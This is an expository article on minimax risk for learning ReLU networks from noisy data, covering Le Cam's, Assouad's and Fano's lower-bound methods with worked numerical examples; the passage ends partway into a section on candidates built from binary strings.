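# Minimax risk and the limits of learning neural networks from noisy data

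## Regression with noise and the definition of minimax risk

Minimax risk is the smallest worst-case error that any method of learning from data can guarantee over a given set of possible truths. The concept comes from statistical decision theory, which treats estimation as a decision under uncertainty. Statisticians use it as a benchmark. If a method's guaranteed error is close to the minimax risk, nobody can improve on that guarantee much without assuming more about the problem. If the gap is wide, either a better method exists or someone has yet to prove a sharper theorem.

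A neural network with unknown weights turns inputs into outputs, noise disturbs the outputs, and a learner receives n of these noisy examples. Theorists usually describe how closely the learner can reproduce the network by the rate at which the error shrinks as n grows, ignoring constant factors. Some theorems give an error that falls like 1/n and others like 1/√n. Cutting the error tenfold takes ten times as many examples at the rate 1/n and a hundred times as many at 1/√n. *How Many Samples Are Needed to Train a Deep Neural Network?* (Golestaneh, Taheri and Lederer, 2024) argues that 1/√n is the correct rate for deep learning. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds of order 1/n for fixed architectures, with a logarithmic factor between them. Both papers start from the same definition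 of minimax risk, so any explanation of their different rates has to begin with the parts of that definition.

### The model and the networks

The data are n pairs (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ). Each X is a list of d numbers, such as the measurements of a house, and each Y is a single number, such as its price. The model is

Y = f*(X) + ξ,

where f* is the unknown target function and ξ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent of X. The pairs are independent of one another, and the inputs all come from one distribution. Authors differ over that distribution: Golestaneh and colleagues take standard Gaussian inputs, while Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their review *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, take inputs from the unit cube.

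In most of the theorems about networks, f* is itself a ReLU network. A unit in such a network forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. In symbols, it outputs max(0, z). With one hidden layer of m units the whole network is

f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘ·max(0, wₘ·x + bₘ) + β.

Here wⱼ is the vector of incoming weights of unit j, bⱼ is its bias and aⱼ is its outgoing weight. The width of a layer is its number of units. A deeper network feeds the outputs of one hidden layer into the next, and its depth is the number of layers, but papers count layers differently. Golestaneh and colleagues count hidden layers and leave out the biases, whereas Jiao and colleagues count weight matrices, so for them a network with one hidden layer has depth two. If biases count as weights, the network above has (d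 + 2)m + 1 weights, which is 61 for ten inputs and five hidden units.

### Noise that no one can predict

Suppose a learner settles on some function f and then tries it on a fresh example. The expected squared prediction error splits into two parts:

E(Y − f(X))² = σ² + ‖f − f*‖².

Here ‖f − f*‖² is the average of (f(X) − f*(X))² over new inputs. The split follows from squaring Y − f(X) = ξ + (f*(X) − f(X)). The cross term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero and does not depend on X.

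The first part of the test error, σ², would remain even if f* were known exactly. Learning can reduce only the second part, the squared estimation error, so the theory concerns that part alone. With σ = 1, a test error of 1.02 corresponds to a squared estimation error of 0.02. A plot of test error against n levels off at σ², so finding the rate requires subtracting σ² first.

### Why the error concerns predictions and not weights

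If f* is a network, the distance between the learned weights and the true ones is a poor measure of error, because many settings of the weights produce the same function. For example, the single unit 3·max(0, 2x − 1) equals 6·max(0, x − 0.5) at every x, though the second has half the incoming weight and bias and twice the outgoing weight. The same rescaling works for any positive factor c, since max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z), so two weight settings for one function can be arbitrarily far apart. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights also leaves the function unchanged, because the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter, and five units can be ordered in 120 ways.

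Different settings of a network's weights can generate outputs with exactly the same probabilities, and no amount of data can then determine which setting is the true one. A learner could therefore predict perfectly and still have a large error in the weights, without any flaw in its method.

The weight count therefore overstates how much there is to learn. Deng and colleagues show that rescaling removes one degree of freedom per hidden unit, which leaves 56 of the 61 in the example. They also prove that, within a broad class of smooth transformations of the whole weight space, only swaps and rescalings preserve the function at every setting. Particular settings can have extra freedom. For example, if a unit's input never rises above zero, the unit contributes nothing and its outgoing weight can take any value. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four mechanisms that create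 this freedom and gives conditions under which a sizeable part of weight space has none.

Another reason to work with predictions rather than weights is that much of the theory takes f* to be a smooth function that no network reproduces exactly, so there are no true weights to compare with.

### From one estimator to the minimax risk

An estimator, written f̂, is any rule that turns the n training examples into a function. Gradient descent on a network, an exact least-squares fit, and a rule that always returns the zero function are all estimators. The definition does not limit computing time.

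The first step is to fix one estimator and one target. The risk is the squared estimation error averaged over random training sets:

R(f̂, f*) = E‖f̂ − f*‖².

For one estimator this is a whole curve, with a value for each possible target, and the curves of two estimators can cross. The simplest example is the estimation of a mean, which is regression with a constant target f*(x) = θ. Take n = 100 and σ = 1. Kandasamy, in the course *Theoretical Foundations of Machine Learning*, compares the sample mean with a shrunken version, α times the sample mean. The sample mean has risk σ²/n = 0.01 for every θ. The shrunken version has risk

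θ²(1 − α)² + α²σ²/n.

The first term is the squared bias, which arises because the shrunken estimate equals αθ on average instead of θ. The second is the variance. Half the sample mean, α = 1/2, has risk 0.0025 + 0.25θ². When θ is near zero, this is about a quarter of the sample mean's risk. The two risks are equal when 0.25θ² = 0.0075, which is at |θ| ≈ 0.17. Beyond that point half the sample mean is worse, and soon much worse. The table also includes the rule that returns 0 regardless of the data, which has risk θ².

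| True mean θ | Sample mean | Half the sample mean | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.065 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2525 | 1 |

No estimator can have the lowest risk in every row. It would have to match the zero risk of the always-0 rule at θ = 0, of the always-1 rule at θ = 1, and so on, but no estimator can avoid error at every θ when the data are noisy. Comparing estimators therefore requires reducing each risk curve to one number. One option is to average the curve over the possible targets, weighted by a probability distribution. The minimax approach instead takes the curve's highest point.

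So the second step is to fix a class F of possible targets and find the estimator's worst risk over it. The third is to choose the estimator whose worst risk is smallest. Together they give the minimax risk:

R*ₙ(F) = inf over f̂ of [ sup over f* in F of E‖f̂ − f*‖² ].

Mathematicians write "inf" and "sup" for minimum and maximum because in some problems no estimator or target quite attains the extreme value.

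If θ can be any real number, half the sample mean has unbounded worst-case risk, so the sample mean, with a worst-case risk of 0.01, is the better choice. If θ is known to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the worst-case risk of half the sample mean falls to 0.005, while that of the sample mean stays at 0.01, so the sample mean is no longer the best estimator. The noise and sample size are the same in both problems, and only the class of possible values of θ differs. Making the class smaller either lowers the minimax risk or leaves it unchanged.

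According to Harold Freeman's article on Abraham Wald in the *International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences* (2008), Wald introduced risk functions and the principle of minimising the maximum risk in a 1939 paper, though scholars have disagreed about how much he owed to John von Neumann's 1928 work on games. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Wald called the minimax solution reasonable when no probability distribution over the possible truths exists, or when the experimenter does not know it. He also described estimation as a game in which Nature picks the truth and the experimenter picks the estimator. He conceded that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did. The same reservation applies to neural networks, since a real problem need not resemble the worst one.

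### What a lower bound means

A lower bound L on the minimax risk means that for every estimator there is a target in the class at which that estimator's risk is at least L, or arbitrarily close to L. The hard target can depend on the estimator. For example, the always-0 rule does badly when the mean is far from zero, and the always-5 rule does badly when the mean is zero. The much stronger claim that a single target is hard for every estimator is false, because for any target f*, the rule that always returns f* has zero risk at f*.

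The hard target may also change with n. Kandasamy gives the example of estimating a function's value at one point from noisy observations scattered along an interval, where the function can be any whose slope never exceeds a fixed limit. The proof of the lower bound compares the zero function with a small tent-shaped function centred on that point. With a slope limit of 1 and σ = 1, the tent is about 0.28 high at n = 100 and about 0.028 high at n = 100,000. The taller tent would be easy to detect with 100,000 observations, so the proof uses a smaller tent as n grows.

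A minimax bound of order 1/√n does not describe the learning curve of any one network. The error for every fixed target in the class might eventually fall faster than 1/√n, even though at each n some target still has an error of that order. The bound also implies nothing about the easier targets in the class, even if they make up nearly all of it.

A lower bound is also specific to an observation model. In their review, Jiao and colleagues assume Gaussian noise for the lower bound on smooth functions but bounded noise for some of the upper bounds. They therefore compare the exponents rather than treat the results as two bounds on the same quantity.

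Within its model, though, a lower bound applies to every method, including those nobody has invented yet, those that would take too long to run, and those that use σ, the class F and the input distribution, which practitioners usually don't know. If the bound is high, the data are insufficient, and no algorithm can make up for that. A low minimax risk guarantees only that some estimator does well on the whole class, and that estimator may have little in common with how people actually train networks.

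Proofs often use the fact that a lower bound for one class of targets also holds for every class that contains it, because adding targets cannot reduce the worst-case risk. Golestaneh and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound for deep networks from a simple family that behaves like a network with one hidden layer.

### Upper bounds and matching

If one estimator has risk at most U at every target in the class, the minimax risk is at most U, so a single estimator is enough to prove an upper bound. For example, when estimating a mean with n = 100 and σ = 1, the sample mean gives U = σ²/n = 0.01.

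The lower bound is harder, because it has to cover all estimators at once. Kandasamy's argument uses the fact that a maximum is never smaller than an average. Draw θ at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ². Standard formulas give the smallest average risk that any estimator can have in this set-up:

1 / (1/τ² + n/σ²).

With τ = 1 that is 0.0099, and with τ = 10 it is 0.009999. No estimator's worst-case risk can be lower than any of these values, which approach 0.01 as τ grows. The minimax risk is therefore exactly 0.01, and the sample mean attains it.

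Exact minimax risks are rarely known, and most theorists settle for the rate. Kandasamy's second example shows what is lost by doing so. Let the data be n = 100 tosses of a coin whose probability of heads is unknown. The observed fraction of heads has a worst risk of 1/(4n) = 0.0025, which occurs when the coin is fair. Multiplying the fraction by 10/11 and adding 1/22 moves it slightly towards one half and reduces the worst risk to 1/484, or about 0.0021, the lowest possible. The observed fraction is therefore not quite optimal, but its worst risk and the minimax risk are both of order 1/n, and their ratio tends to 1 as n grows. When an upper bound from one estimator and a lower bound for all estimators have the same rate, the bounds match, and the rate of the minimax risk is known even if the constant is not.

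For a fixed architecture with S weights, H hidden units and bounded weights, Deng and colleagues show that the minimax risk is at least about σ²(S − H)/n once n is large. They also show that least squares, which picks the network with the smallest squared error on the training data, has risk at most of order (S − H)·log(n)/n when f* belongs to the class. The two rates agree up to the logarithm, but bounds with similar rates can still leave the size of the error at a realistic n very uncertain. For the network with 61 weights, σ = 1 and n = 10,000, the lower bound's leading term is 0.0056, while the upper bound is above 3.7, several hundred times as large. The upper bound also applies only to the best-fitting network, which ordinary training may not find.

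### Telling two functions apart: KL divergence

The lower bounds for networks rest on a simple idea: if the data cannot reveal which of two candidate functions produced them, no estimator can be close to the right one every time. To turn the idea into a number, theorists use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how easily an observer can tell data from one distribution P apart from data from another, Q. If p and q are the two densities and Z is a draw from P, then

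KL(P, Q) = E[log(p(Z)/q(Z))],

with the natural logarithm. The ratio inside is the factor by which the observation Z favours P over Q. The divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise.

For regression the calculation is short. Suppose f is the true function and g is a rival. Under f, the density of an example (x, y) is the density of the input x times a Gaussian density for y centred at f(x). Under g, the Gaussian sits at g(x) instead. The inputs come from the same distribution either way, so their density cancels from the ratio, and its logarithm is

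[(y − g(x))² − (y − f(x))²] / (2σ²).

Since f is true, y equals f(x) + ξ. Substituting this turns the expression into

[(f(x) − g(x))² + 2ξ(f(x) − g(x))] / (2σ²).

The term with ξ averages to zero. Averaging what remains over the inputs gives ‖f − g‖²/(2σ²) for one example. For n independent examples the likelihood ratios multiply, their logarithms add, and the total is

KL = n‖f − g‖² / (2σ²).

With n = 100, σ = 1 and ‖f − g‖² = 0.02, the divergence is 100 × 0.02 / 2 = 1. The likelihood ratio of the true function to the wrong one then has a geometric mean of e, about 2.7, which is weak evidence. Its logarithm has a standard deviation of about 1.4 across training sets, and in roughly one training set out of four the wrong function has the higher likelihood. At n = 1,000 the same two functions have a divergence of 10, and such mistakes become rare.

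The squared distance ‖f − g‖² in this formula also defines the squared estimation error, so it controls both how large the error is when an estimator confuses f with g and how likely that confusion is. Setting the divergence to 1 gives ‖f − g‖² = 2σ²/n. The squared distance between two functions that the data can barely distinguish therefore shrinks like 1/n as the sample grows.

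## Proofs that compare two candidate networks: Le Cam's method

Le Cam's method, named after the statistician Lucien Le Cam, derives a lower bound on the minimax risk from the difficulty of telling two functions apart. Kim (2018), in *Minimax lower bounds I*, dates it to 1973. The proof uses two candidates from the class, f₀ and f₁, and depends only on how far apart they are and how much the distributions of their data overlap.

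### Turning an estimator into a test

Let ‖f₀ − f₁‖ = 2δ. Any estimator f̂ defines a test, meaning a rule that guesses which candidate produced the data. The test chooses the candidate closer to f̂.

Suppose f₀ is true and the test wrongly names f₁. Then f̂ is at least as close to f₁ as to f₀. By the triangle inequality its distances to the two candidates add up to at least 2δ, so the larger one, ‖f̂ − f₀‖, is at least δ. Every wrong guess therefore comes with a squared error of at least δ², which gives

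E‖f̂ − f₀‖² ≥ δ² × (probability that the test is wrong when f₀ is true),

and the same holds with f₀ and f₁ exchanged. An accurate estimator would thus yield a reliable test, and where no reliable test exists, no accurate estimator does either. Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Minimax Theory*, sets out the argument in this form.

How reliable can a test be? The answer depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions of the data, P₀ and P₁. This is the largest gap between the probabilities that they assign to the same event:

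TV(P₀, P₁) = max over events A of |P₀(A) − P₁(A)|.

The total variation distance TV is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap at all. A test is defined by the event A on which it chooses f₁. Its two error probabilities are P₀(A) and 1 − P₁(A), which add up to 1 − (P₁(A) − P₀(A)). The largest possible value of P₁(A) − P₀(A) is TV, so the smallest attainable sum of errors is 1 − TV. The test that chooses the candidate with the higher likelihood attains this minimum.

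If the KL divergence between two functions is 1, each error probability of this test is about 0.24, so the total variation is about 0.52.

The worst-case risk of f̂ is at least the average of its risks at f₀ and f₁. Putting the pieces together,

minimax risk ≥ (δ²/2)(1 − TV).

### Choosing the distance

The total variation between two sets of n noisy examples rarely has a simple formula, but the KL divergence does, and Pinsker's inequality links the two:

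TV ≤ √(KL/2).

Candidates 2δ apart have KL = n(2δ)²/(2σ²) = 2nδ²/σ², so their total variation is at most δ√n/σ. Taking δ = σ/(2√n) makes this 1/2, and the bound becomes

minimax risk ≥ (1/2) × σ²/(4n) × (1/2) = σ²/(16n).

Scarlett (2024), in *An Introduction to Statistical Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning*, obtains the same figure for estimating a mean. The value of δ must be large enough that confusing the candidates causes a substantial error, but small enough that the data can't reliably distinguish them. The table uses σ = 1 and n = 100.

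| δ | Total variation, at most | Lower bound on the minimax risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.00023 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.00063 |
| 0.067 | 0.67 | 0.00074 |
| 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.00041 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

The best δ is 2σ/(3√n), which raises the bound only to 2σ²/(27n). The exact minimax risk for a mean is σ²/n, or 0.01 here, so the method gives the right rate but a constant more than ten times too small, which people who use it mostly accept.

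Pinsker's inequality gives no information once the KL divergence reaches 2, because its upper bound on total variation is then at least 1, and total variation never exceeds 1. Kandasamy instead uses the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which implies that the two error probabilities always add up to at least e^(−KL)/2. This bound also gives a minimum sample size for a reliable test. For example, with σ = 1, any test that distinguishes the constant function 0 from the constant function 0.1 with at most a 1% chance of each type of error needs at least 644 examples. The natural test, which checks whether the sample mean exceeds 0.05, needs about 2,165.

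### What the bound says about networks

The bound σ²/(16n) holds for any class that contains two networks at distance σ/√n. Raising a network's output bias by σ/√n gives such a pair, because it shifts the output by that amount at every input. In a class without biases, the pair can be the network that always returns zero and a single unit with a small outgoing weight. The bound does not depend on depth, width or the distribution of the inputs.

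The exceptions are classes whose members are all at least a fixed distance apart. If the target must be a constant whole number, for example, the closest candidates are 1 apart. With σ = 1 and 100 examples, a test can tell two such candidates apart with an error probability below one in a million, so the two-candidate bound is practically zero.

The weakness of this bound is that it stays at σ²/(16n) whether the network has one weight or a million. With n = 10 million and σ = 1, the parametric rate for a million weights is 0.1, but the two-candidate bound is about 0.000000006. An estimate of many weights can go wrong in many directions at once, and a single pair of candidates captures only one of them. Kandasamy gives the example of estimating a mean with d coordinates, where the sample mean has risk dσ²/n but two candidates give a bound of order σ²/n for any d.

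Comparing two candidates also cannot show that the squared estimation error falls as slowly as 1/√n, at least for functions with bounded outputs, because the squared distance between the best pair is always of order 1/n. A lower bound of order 1/n is therefore no evidence against a stronger bound of order 1/√n for the same class.

### One test per coordinate: Assouad's method

Assouad's method, which Kim dates to 1983, runs a separate two-way test for each of m coordinates. Take m functions φ₁, …, φₘ, each of size ‖φⱼ‖ = δ, that are nonzero on separate parts of the input space. The candidates are all the sums

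f = v₁φ₁ + … + vₘφₘ,

where each vⱼ is +1 or −1. There are 2ᵐ of them.

Given an estimate f̂, we choose for each j the sign that fits f̂ better on the part of the input space where φⱼ is nonzero. The functions φⱼ and −φⱼ are 2δ apart, so by the argument for two candidates, a wrong sign means a squared error of at least δ² on that part. Errors on separate parts add up, so the total squared error is at least δ² times the number of wrong signs.

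It remains to count the wrong signs. Fix a coordinate j and pair off the candidates that agree everywhere except in the sign vⱼ. Each pair is 2δ apart, exactly as before, and with δ = σ/(2√n) no test of that sign can have an average error probability below 1/4, even if it knows all the other signs. On average over the candidates, then, at least m/4 signs are wrong, and

minimax risk ≥ m × δ²/4 = σ²m/(16n).

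(Oechtering, in *Infotheory for Statistics and Learning*, prints 1/8 instead of 1/16 for the mean of a normal distribution, but the inequality on his slides supports only the smaller constant. The rate is the same.)

For example, let the input be a single number distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and let φⱼ be a tent function on the j-th of 100 equal intervals. A network with one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units can produce all 2¹⁰⁰ sums by changing only that layer's outgoing weights. With σ = 1 and n = 10,000, the required δ is 0.005, which makes each tent about 0.087 high. The bound is then 0.000625, a hundred times the two-candidate bound.

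Assouad's method depends on splitting the error into separate pieces, which is awkward in a deep network because changing one early weight can alter the output almost everywhere. Fano's method compares many candidates together and requires only that they all lie some distance apart. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam* (Yu, 1997) is the standard comparison of the three techniques and connects Assouad's method to each of the other two.

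### One candidate against a mixture

A stronger version of Le Cam's method compares one candidate with a whole family. Suppose we draw a member of the family at random and then generate the data from it. The data then follow an average, or mixture, of the family's distributions, which can be much closer to P₀ than the distribution of any single member is.

Scarlett's example is a hidden clique. Among 1,000 people, each pair is acquainted independently with probability one half. In the rival scenario, one group of 10 is also made to all know one another. If the investigator knew which 10 to check, the test would be easy, since all 45 pairs would be acquainted by chance with probability only 2⁻⁴⁵. Without that knowledge, the investigator cannot reliably tell the two scenarios apart, because billions of groups of 10 people who all know one another arise by chance, and one more makes no visible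 difference.

The same thing happens with many small coefficients. Take n noisy observations of a list of m numbers, and compare the list of zeros with a list of entries ±δ whose signs are random. For m = 10,000 and δ² = σ²/(100n), any particular list of signs has a KL divergence of 50 from the zeros, so a test for that list would almost never fail. However, the total variation between the zeros and the mixture of all sign lists is at most about 0.4, so a learner cannot reliably tell whether the squared length of the list is zero or 100σ²/n. In general, the undetectable squared length is of order √m·σ²/n. This is larger than the bound from a single pair of candidates. It is smaller than Assouad's m·σ²/n, which bounds the error in estimating the entire list rather than only its squared length. *Point vs. mixture, Ingster–Suslina method* (Han, 2021) lists the estimation of such quadratic quantities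 among the problems this technique applies to.

Mixtures can also improve constants. For the absolute error in a one-dimensional mean, Oechtering replaces one of the two candidates with an equal mixture of +θ and −θ, which raises the factor in front of σ/√n in the lower bound from 1/12 to 3/20. This makes the calculation harder, because the KL divergence from a mixture no longer reduces to a squared distance. Krishnamurthy warns that the calculation is often quite challenging.

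### When two candidates are enough

Two candidates often suffice when the goal is a single number, such as a network's average output over new inputs, instead of an entire function. Two networks at distance σ/√n can have averages that differ by as much as σ/√n, so a pair of candidates gives a lower bound of order σ²/n for the squared error. This is the right rate, because the average of the outputs Y in the training data achieves it when the network's outputs are bounded. The rate does not depend on the number of weights, because there is only one average to estimate.

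Kandasamy also derives a lower bound on the error at one point, such as the midpoint of an interval, by comparing the zero function with a tent. If the slope limit is L, a tent of height δ can have a base as narrow as 2δ/L. Its squared distance from zero is then 2δ³/(3L), and n examples give a KL divergence of nδ³/(3σ²L). We can keep this below a constant with δ of order n^(−1/3), so the squared error at the midpoint is at least of order n^(−2/3). This rate is slower than 1/n because few examples fall close enough to the midpoint to help.

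A simple estimator matches this rate by averaging the outputs of all examples within a distance h of the midpoint, where h is of order n^(−1/3). With σ = L = 1, n = 1,000 and h = 0.1, about 200 examples fall within this distance. The noise adds about 0.005 to the squared error, and the slope of the function adds at most 0.01.

Oechtering gives the general recipe for bounding the error in estimating a single number. The bound comes from the pair of functions for which the number differs most, among all pairs whose data are nearly indistinguishable. Half that difference is roughly the error that no estimator can avoid. For the squared length of a list, this bound is too small, and the mixture is necessary.

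### Error at the worst input

Squared estimation error is an average over inputs, so it can be small even when there is a large mistake on a small region. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) instead measure the error at the worst input, which matters in security applications or when new inputs come from a different distribution. They ask how many values of an unknown network a learner must see to know it to within ε at every point of the unit cube.

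Their learner receives exact values, may choose each input after seeing the answers to the earlier ones, may use randomness, and has unlimited computing time. Since σ = 0, the bound σ²/(16n) is zero, so any difficulty must come from something other than noise.

The lower bound uses a small ReLU network whose function is zero everywhere except in one tiny cube, where it rises to a peak. The proof first runs the learner on the network that always returns zero. Every answer is zero, which fixes the m inputs that the learner examines. If the unit cube is divided into more than m equal cells, at least one cell contains none of these inputs. A network with its spike in that cell gives the same answers, so the learner chooses the same inputs and returns the same estimate. That estimate cannot be close to both zero and the peak, so its error on one of the two networks is at least half the height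 of the spike. This is Le Cam's argument with a total variation distance of zero, because the learner sees the same data from both networks.

To handle a learner that makes random choices, Berner and colleagues use a grid fine enough that at least half of its cells always contain no samples. The learner then misses a spike in a randomly chosen cell at least half the time.

The number of samples needed depends on how high the spike can be. If the network's slope cannot exceed K, an error of ε can go undetected only in a cell whose side is at least of order ε/K. The number of such cells, and hence of samples needed, grows like (K/ε)ᵈ for d inputs. Depth can increase K because each layer can multiply the slope.

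Berner and colleagues make every constant explicit. Let each weight and bias be at most c in absolute value, let the width be 3d, and let L be the number of weight matrices. For ε = 1/1024, the learner needs at least

2ᵈ · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2))

samples. With c = 1, d = 3 and L = 3 this is 5,832. A fourth layer raises it to about 4.3 million, and going from three inputs to six at the original depth raises it to about 2.2 billion. For d = 15, c = 2 and L = 7 it is around 10¹⁶⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, though the network has only about 11,000 weights and biases.

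Tighter limits on the weights weaken the result considerably. If the squared weights in each layer sum to at most 1, and so do the squared biases, the lower bound for 15 inputs does not reach one sample until ε falls below 1/11,520. The bound still grows like ε^(−d), but this growth begins only at very high accuracy.

The upper bound on the number of samples needed also grows in proportion to ε^(−d). A learner can achieve it by sampling a regular grid and treating the function as constant around each grid point, because a network with bounded weights has a bounded slope. However, the constants in the upper and lower bounds are so different that, under the same limit on the squared weights, the bounds for 15 inputs differ by a factor of about 10⁷⁰. Berner and colleagues conjecture that neither bound is quite optimal.

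The same spikes barely affect the average error. A spike of height 1 that fills one cell in a million adds less than a millionth to the mean squared error over the cube. Standard results give sample sizes for the average error that grow only polynomially with d, at least when computing time is unlimited. The difficulty is also limited to functions that can change in one place and stay fixed everywhere else. A polynomial in one variable of degree less than m cannot do that, because its exact values at m distinct points determine it.

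Berner and colleagues trained 8,640 networks on exact outputs of randomly generated target networks to see whether spikes cause errors in ordinary training. The networks had one or three inputs and were trained on between 100 and 100,000 samples. The error at the worst input was clearly larger than the average errors, and for networks with one input it seemed to stop improving as samples were added. In the hardest case with 100 samples, the worst-input error was 0.0027 and the root-mean-square error was 0.00039. The gap came from spikes in the target that fell between samples, which is the mechanism of the proof. The experiments cannot test the growth with dimension because they cover at most three inputs. Berner and colleagues leave open whether such failures are typical of the class, and note that a learner that knows more about the target might avoid them.

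## Proofs that compare many candidate networks: Fano's method

Fano's method compares M candidate functions at once, where M can be extremely large. Like Le Cam's method, it first turns an estimator into a guess about which candidate produced the data. It then bounds the accuracy of that guess by comparing the information in n noisy examples with the information needed to single out one candidate among M. Le Cam's method instead bounds the accuracy by measuring the overlap between two distributions.

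Fano's method rests on an inequality from communication theory that Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s while teaching a seminar at MIT. The inequality limits how reliably a receiver can decode a message sent over a noisy channel. In regression, the unknown function corresponds to the message and the training data to the received signal.

### Packings

A packing at distance 2δ is a finite set of functions f₁, …, f_M from the class, any two of which satisfy ‖fⱼ − fₖ‖ ≥ 2δ. The distance is an average over inputs, so two networks that differ only on inputs that never occur are at distance zero and cannot both belong to a packing. When the data lie on a low-dimensional surface, the input distribution must therefore put enough probability near each point of the surface to keep the candidates far enough apart. Jiao and colleagues point out that the dimension of the surface alone does not guarantee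 this separation.

Draw an index J uniformly from 1 to M, generate the training data from f_J, and run any estimator on them. Let Ĵ be the index of the candidate closest to the estimate. As in Le Cam's method, a wrong guess means a squared error of at least δ², and the worst-case risk is at least the average over the candidates, so

minimax risk ≥ δ² × (probability that Ĵ ≠ J).

### Mutual information and Fano's inequality

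Before any data arrive, J is equally likely to be any of M values. Information theorists measure this uncertainty by the entropy, which is log M here. The mutual information I between J and the data is the average amount by which the data reduce the entropy. It equals

I = (1/M) × [KL(P₁, P̄) + … + KL(P_M, P̄)],

where Pⱼ is the distribution of all n examples when fⱼ is the target, and P̄ is the equal mixture of P₁, …, P_M. If every candidate gives the data the same distribution, I is zero. If the data always identify the candidate, I is log M.

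Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, illustrate the idea with yes-or-no questions, where each answer gives at most one bit (log 2) of information. Identifying one of about a million candidates (2²⁰) with at most a 10% chance of error then takes at least 17 answers, whatever the questions are.

The proof of Fano's inequality asks how much uncertainty about J remains for someone who knows only the guess Ĵ. Two questions would settle the matter. The first is whether the guess is right, and a yes-or-no answer resolves at most log 2. The second arises only if the guess is wrong, which happens with probability p, and it leaves M − 1 possibilities, so it resolves at most log(M − 1). The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most log 2 + p·log M. It is also at least log M − I, because Ĵ is computed from the data and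 cannot carry more information about J than the data do. Putting the two together gives

p ≥ 1 − (I + log 2)/log M.

For example, with 1,024 candidates and I = 2, every method of guessing is wrong at least 61% of the time. Substituting the inequality into the bound on the risk gives

minimax risk ≥ δ² × [1 − (I + log 2)/log M].

Kim (2026) states the bound in this form in *Book review*, a set of slides on a textbook chapter about minimax lower bounds. In particular, if log M is at least 2(I + log 2), the minimax risk is at least δ²/2.

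Fano's method gives weak bounds when there are few candidates. With M = 2, the right-hand side of the simplified inequality is never positive, and Scarlett and Cevher recommend the unsimplified inequality for that case. Kim's slides apply the simplified version to a one-dimensional mean with the three candidates 0, 2δ and −2δ and obtain σ²/(320n). This is a twentieth of the σ²/(16n) that Le Cam's method gives with two candidates.

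A trained network usually depends on random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, as well as on the data. *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Wang and Wu, 2024) develops a variant of Fano's method for such randomised estimators.

### Candidates kept close together

The mutual information depends on the mixture P̄, which has no simple formula. Fortunately, replacing P̄ in the definition of I by any other distribution Q can only increase the average, because the mixture is the distribution closest to all the Pⱼ on average. If Q is the distribution of the data under some function h, the KL formula for regression gives

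I ≤ (n/(2σ²)) × (largest ‖fⱼ − h‖² over the candidates).

A cruder bound, common in textbooks, uses the candidates themselves in place of h and says that I is at most the largest KL divergence between any two of them. Under either bound, the learner gets little information when all the candidates lie in a small region. The local form of Fano's method uses this fact.

As with two candidates, δ has to be large enough that a wrong guess causes a large error, but small enough that a wrong guess is likely. With many candidates, a smaller δ also lets more of them fit in the class, which makes a wrong guess more likely. Scarlett and Cevher describe choosing the candidates as something of an art, since a good set often looks obvious only after someone has found it.

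A linear layer gives a concrete example of the trade-off. Let the target be f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ, with independent inputs of mean zero and variance one. The squared distance between two such functions is the sum of the squared differences between their weights. From the ball of weight vectors within 4δ of zero, choose candidates at least 2δ apart until no more fit. Every point of the ball is then within 2δ of some candidate, so balls of radius 2δ around the M candidates cover it. The volume of a ball in m dimensions is proportional to the m-th power of its radius, so M is at least (4δ/2δ)ᵐ = 2ᵐ, and log M is at least m·log 2.

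Two candidates are at most 8δ apart, so I is at most n(8δ)²/(2σ²) = 32nδ²/σ². The resulting bound is

δ² × [1 − (32nδ²/σ² + log 2)/(m·log 2)].

For m = 100, the packing has at least 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) candidates, so log M is at least 69.3. The table shows the effect of varying δ.

| nδ²/σ² | Information, at most | Probability of a wrong guess, at least | Lower bound on the minimax risk |
|---|---|---|---|
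| 0.25 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.22σ²/n |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.76 | 0.38σ²/n |
| 1.07 | 34 | 0.50 | 0.53σ²/n |
| 1.5 | 48 | 0.30 | 0.45σ²/n |
| 2 | 64 | 0.07 | 0.13σ²/n |

The best choice makes a wrong guess about as likely as a right one and gives 0.53σ²/n for m = 100. The same calculation gives 5.4σ²/n for m = 1,000. When n is much larger than m, least squares has a risk of roughly mσ²/n, which is 100σ²/n and 1,000σ²/n in these cases. The lower bound correctly grows in proportion to m, but it is nearly 190 times too small.

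Part of the loss comes from the pairwise bound on I. Every candidate is within 4δ of zero, so taking h = 0 reduces the bound on I from 32nδ²/σ² to 8nδ²/σ². This makes the final lower bound four times larger, 2.1σ²/n for m = 100, which is still about 47 times smaller than the risk of least squares.

### Candidates built from binary strings

The volume argument works for a linear layer because distance between functions is the same as distance between weights. In a network the two distances generally differ, so many proofs build their candidates from strings of signs instead. One example is the set of sums ±φ₁ ± … ± φₘ from Assouad's method, where each φⱼ has size τ.

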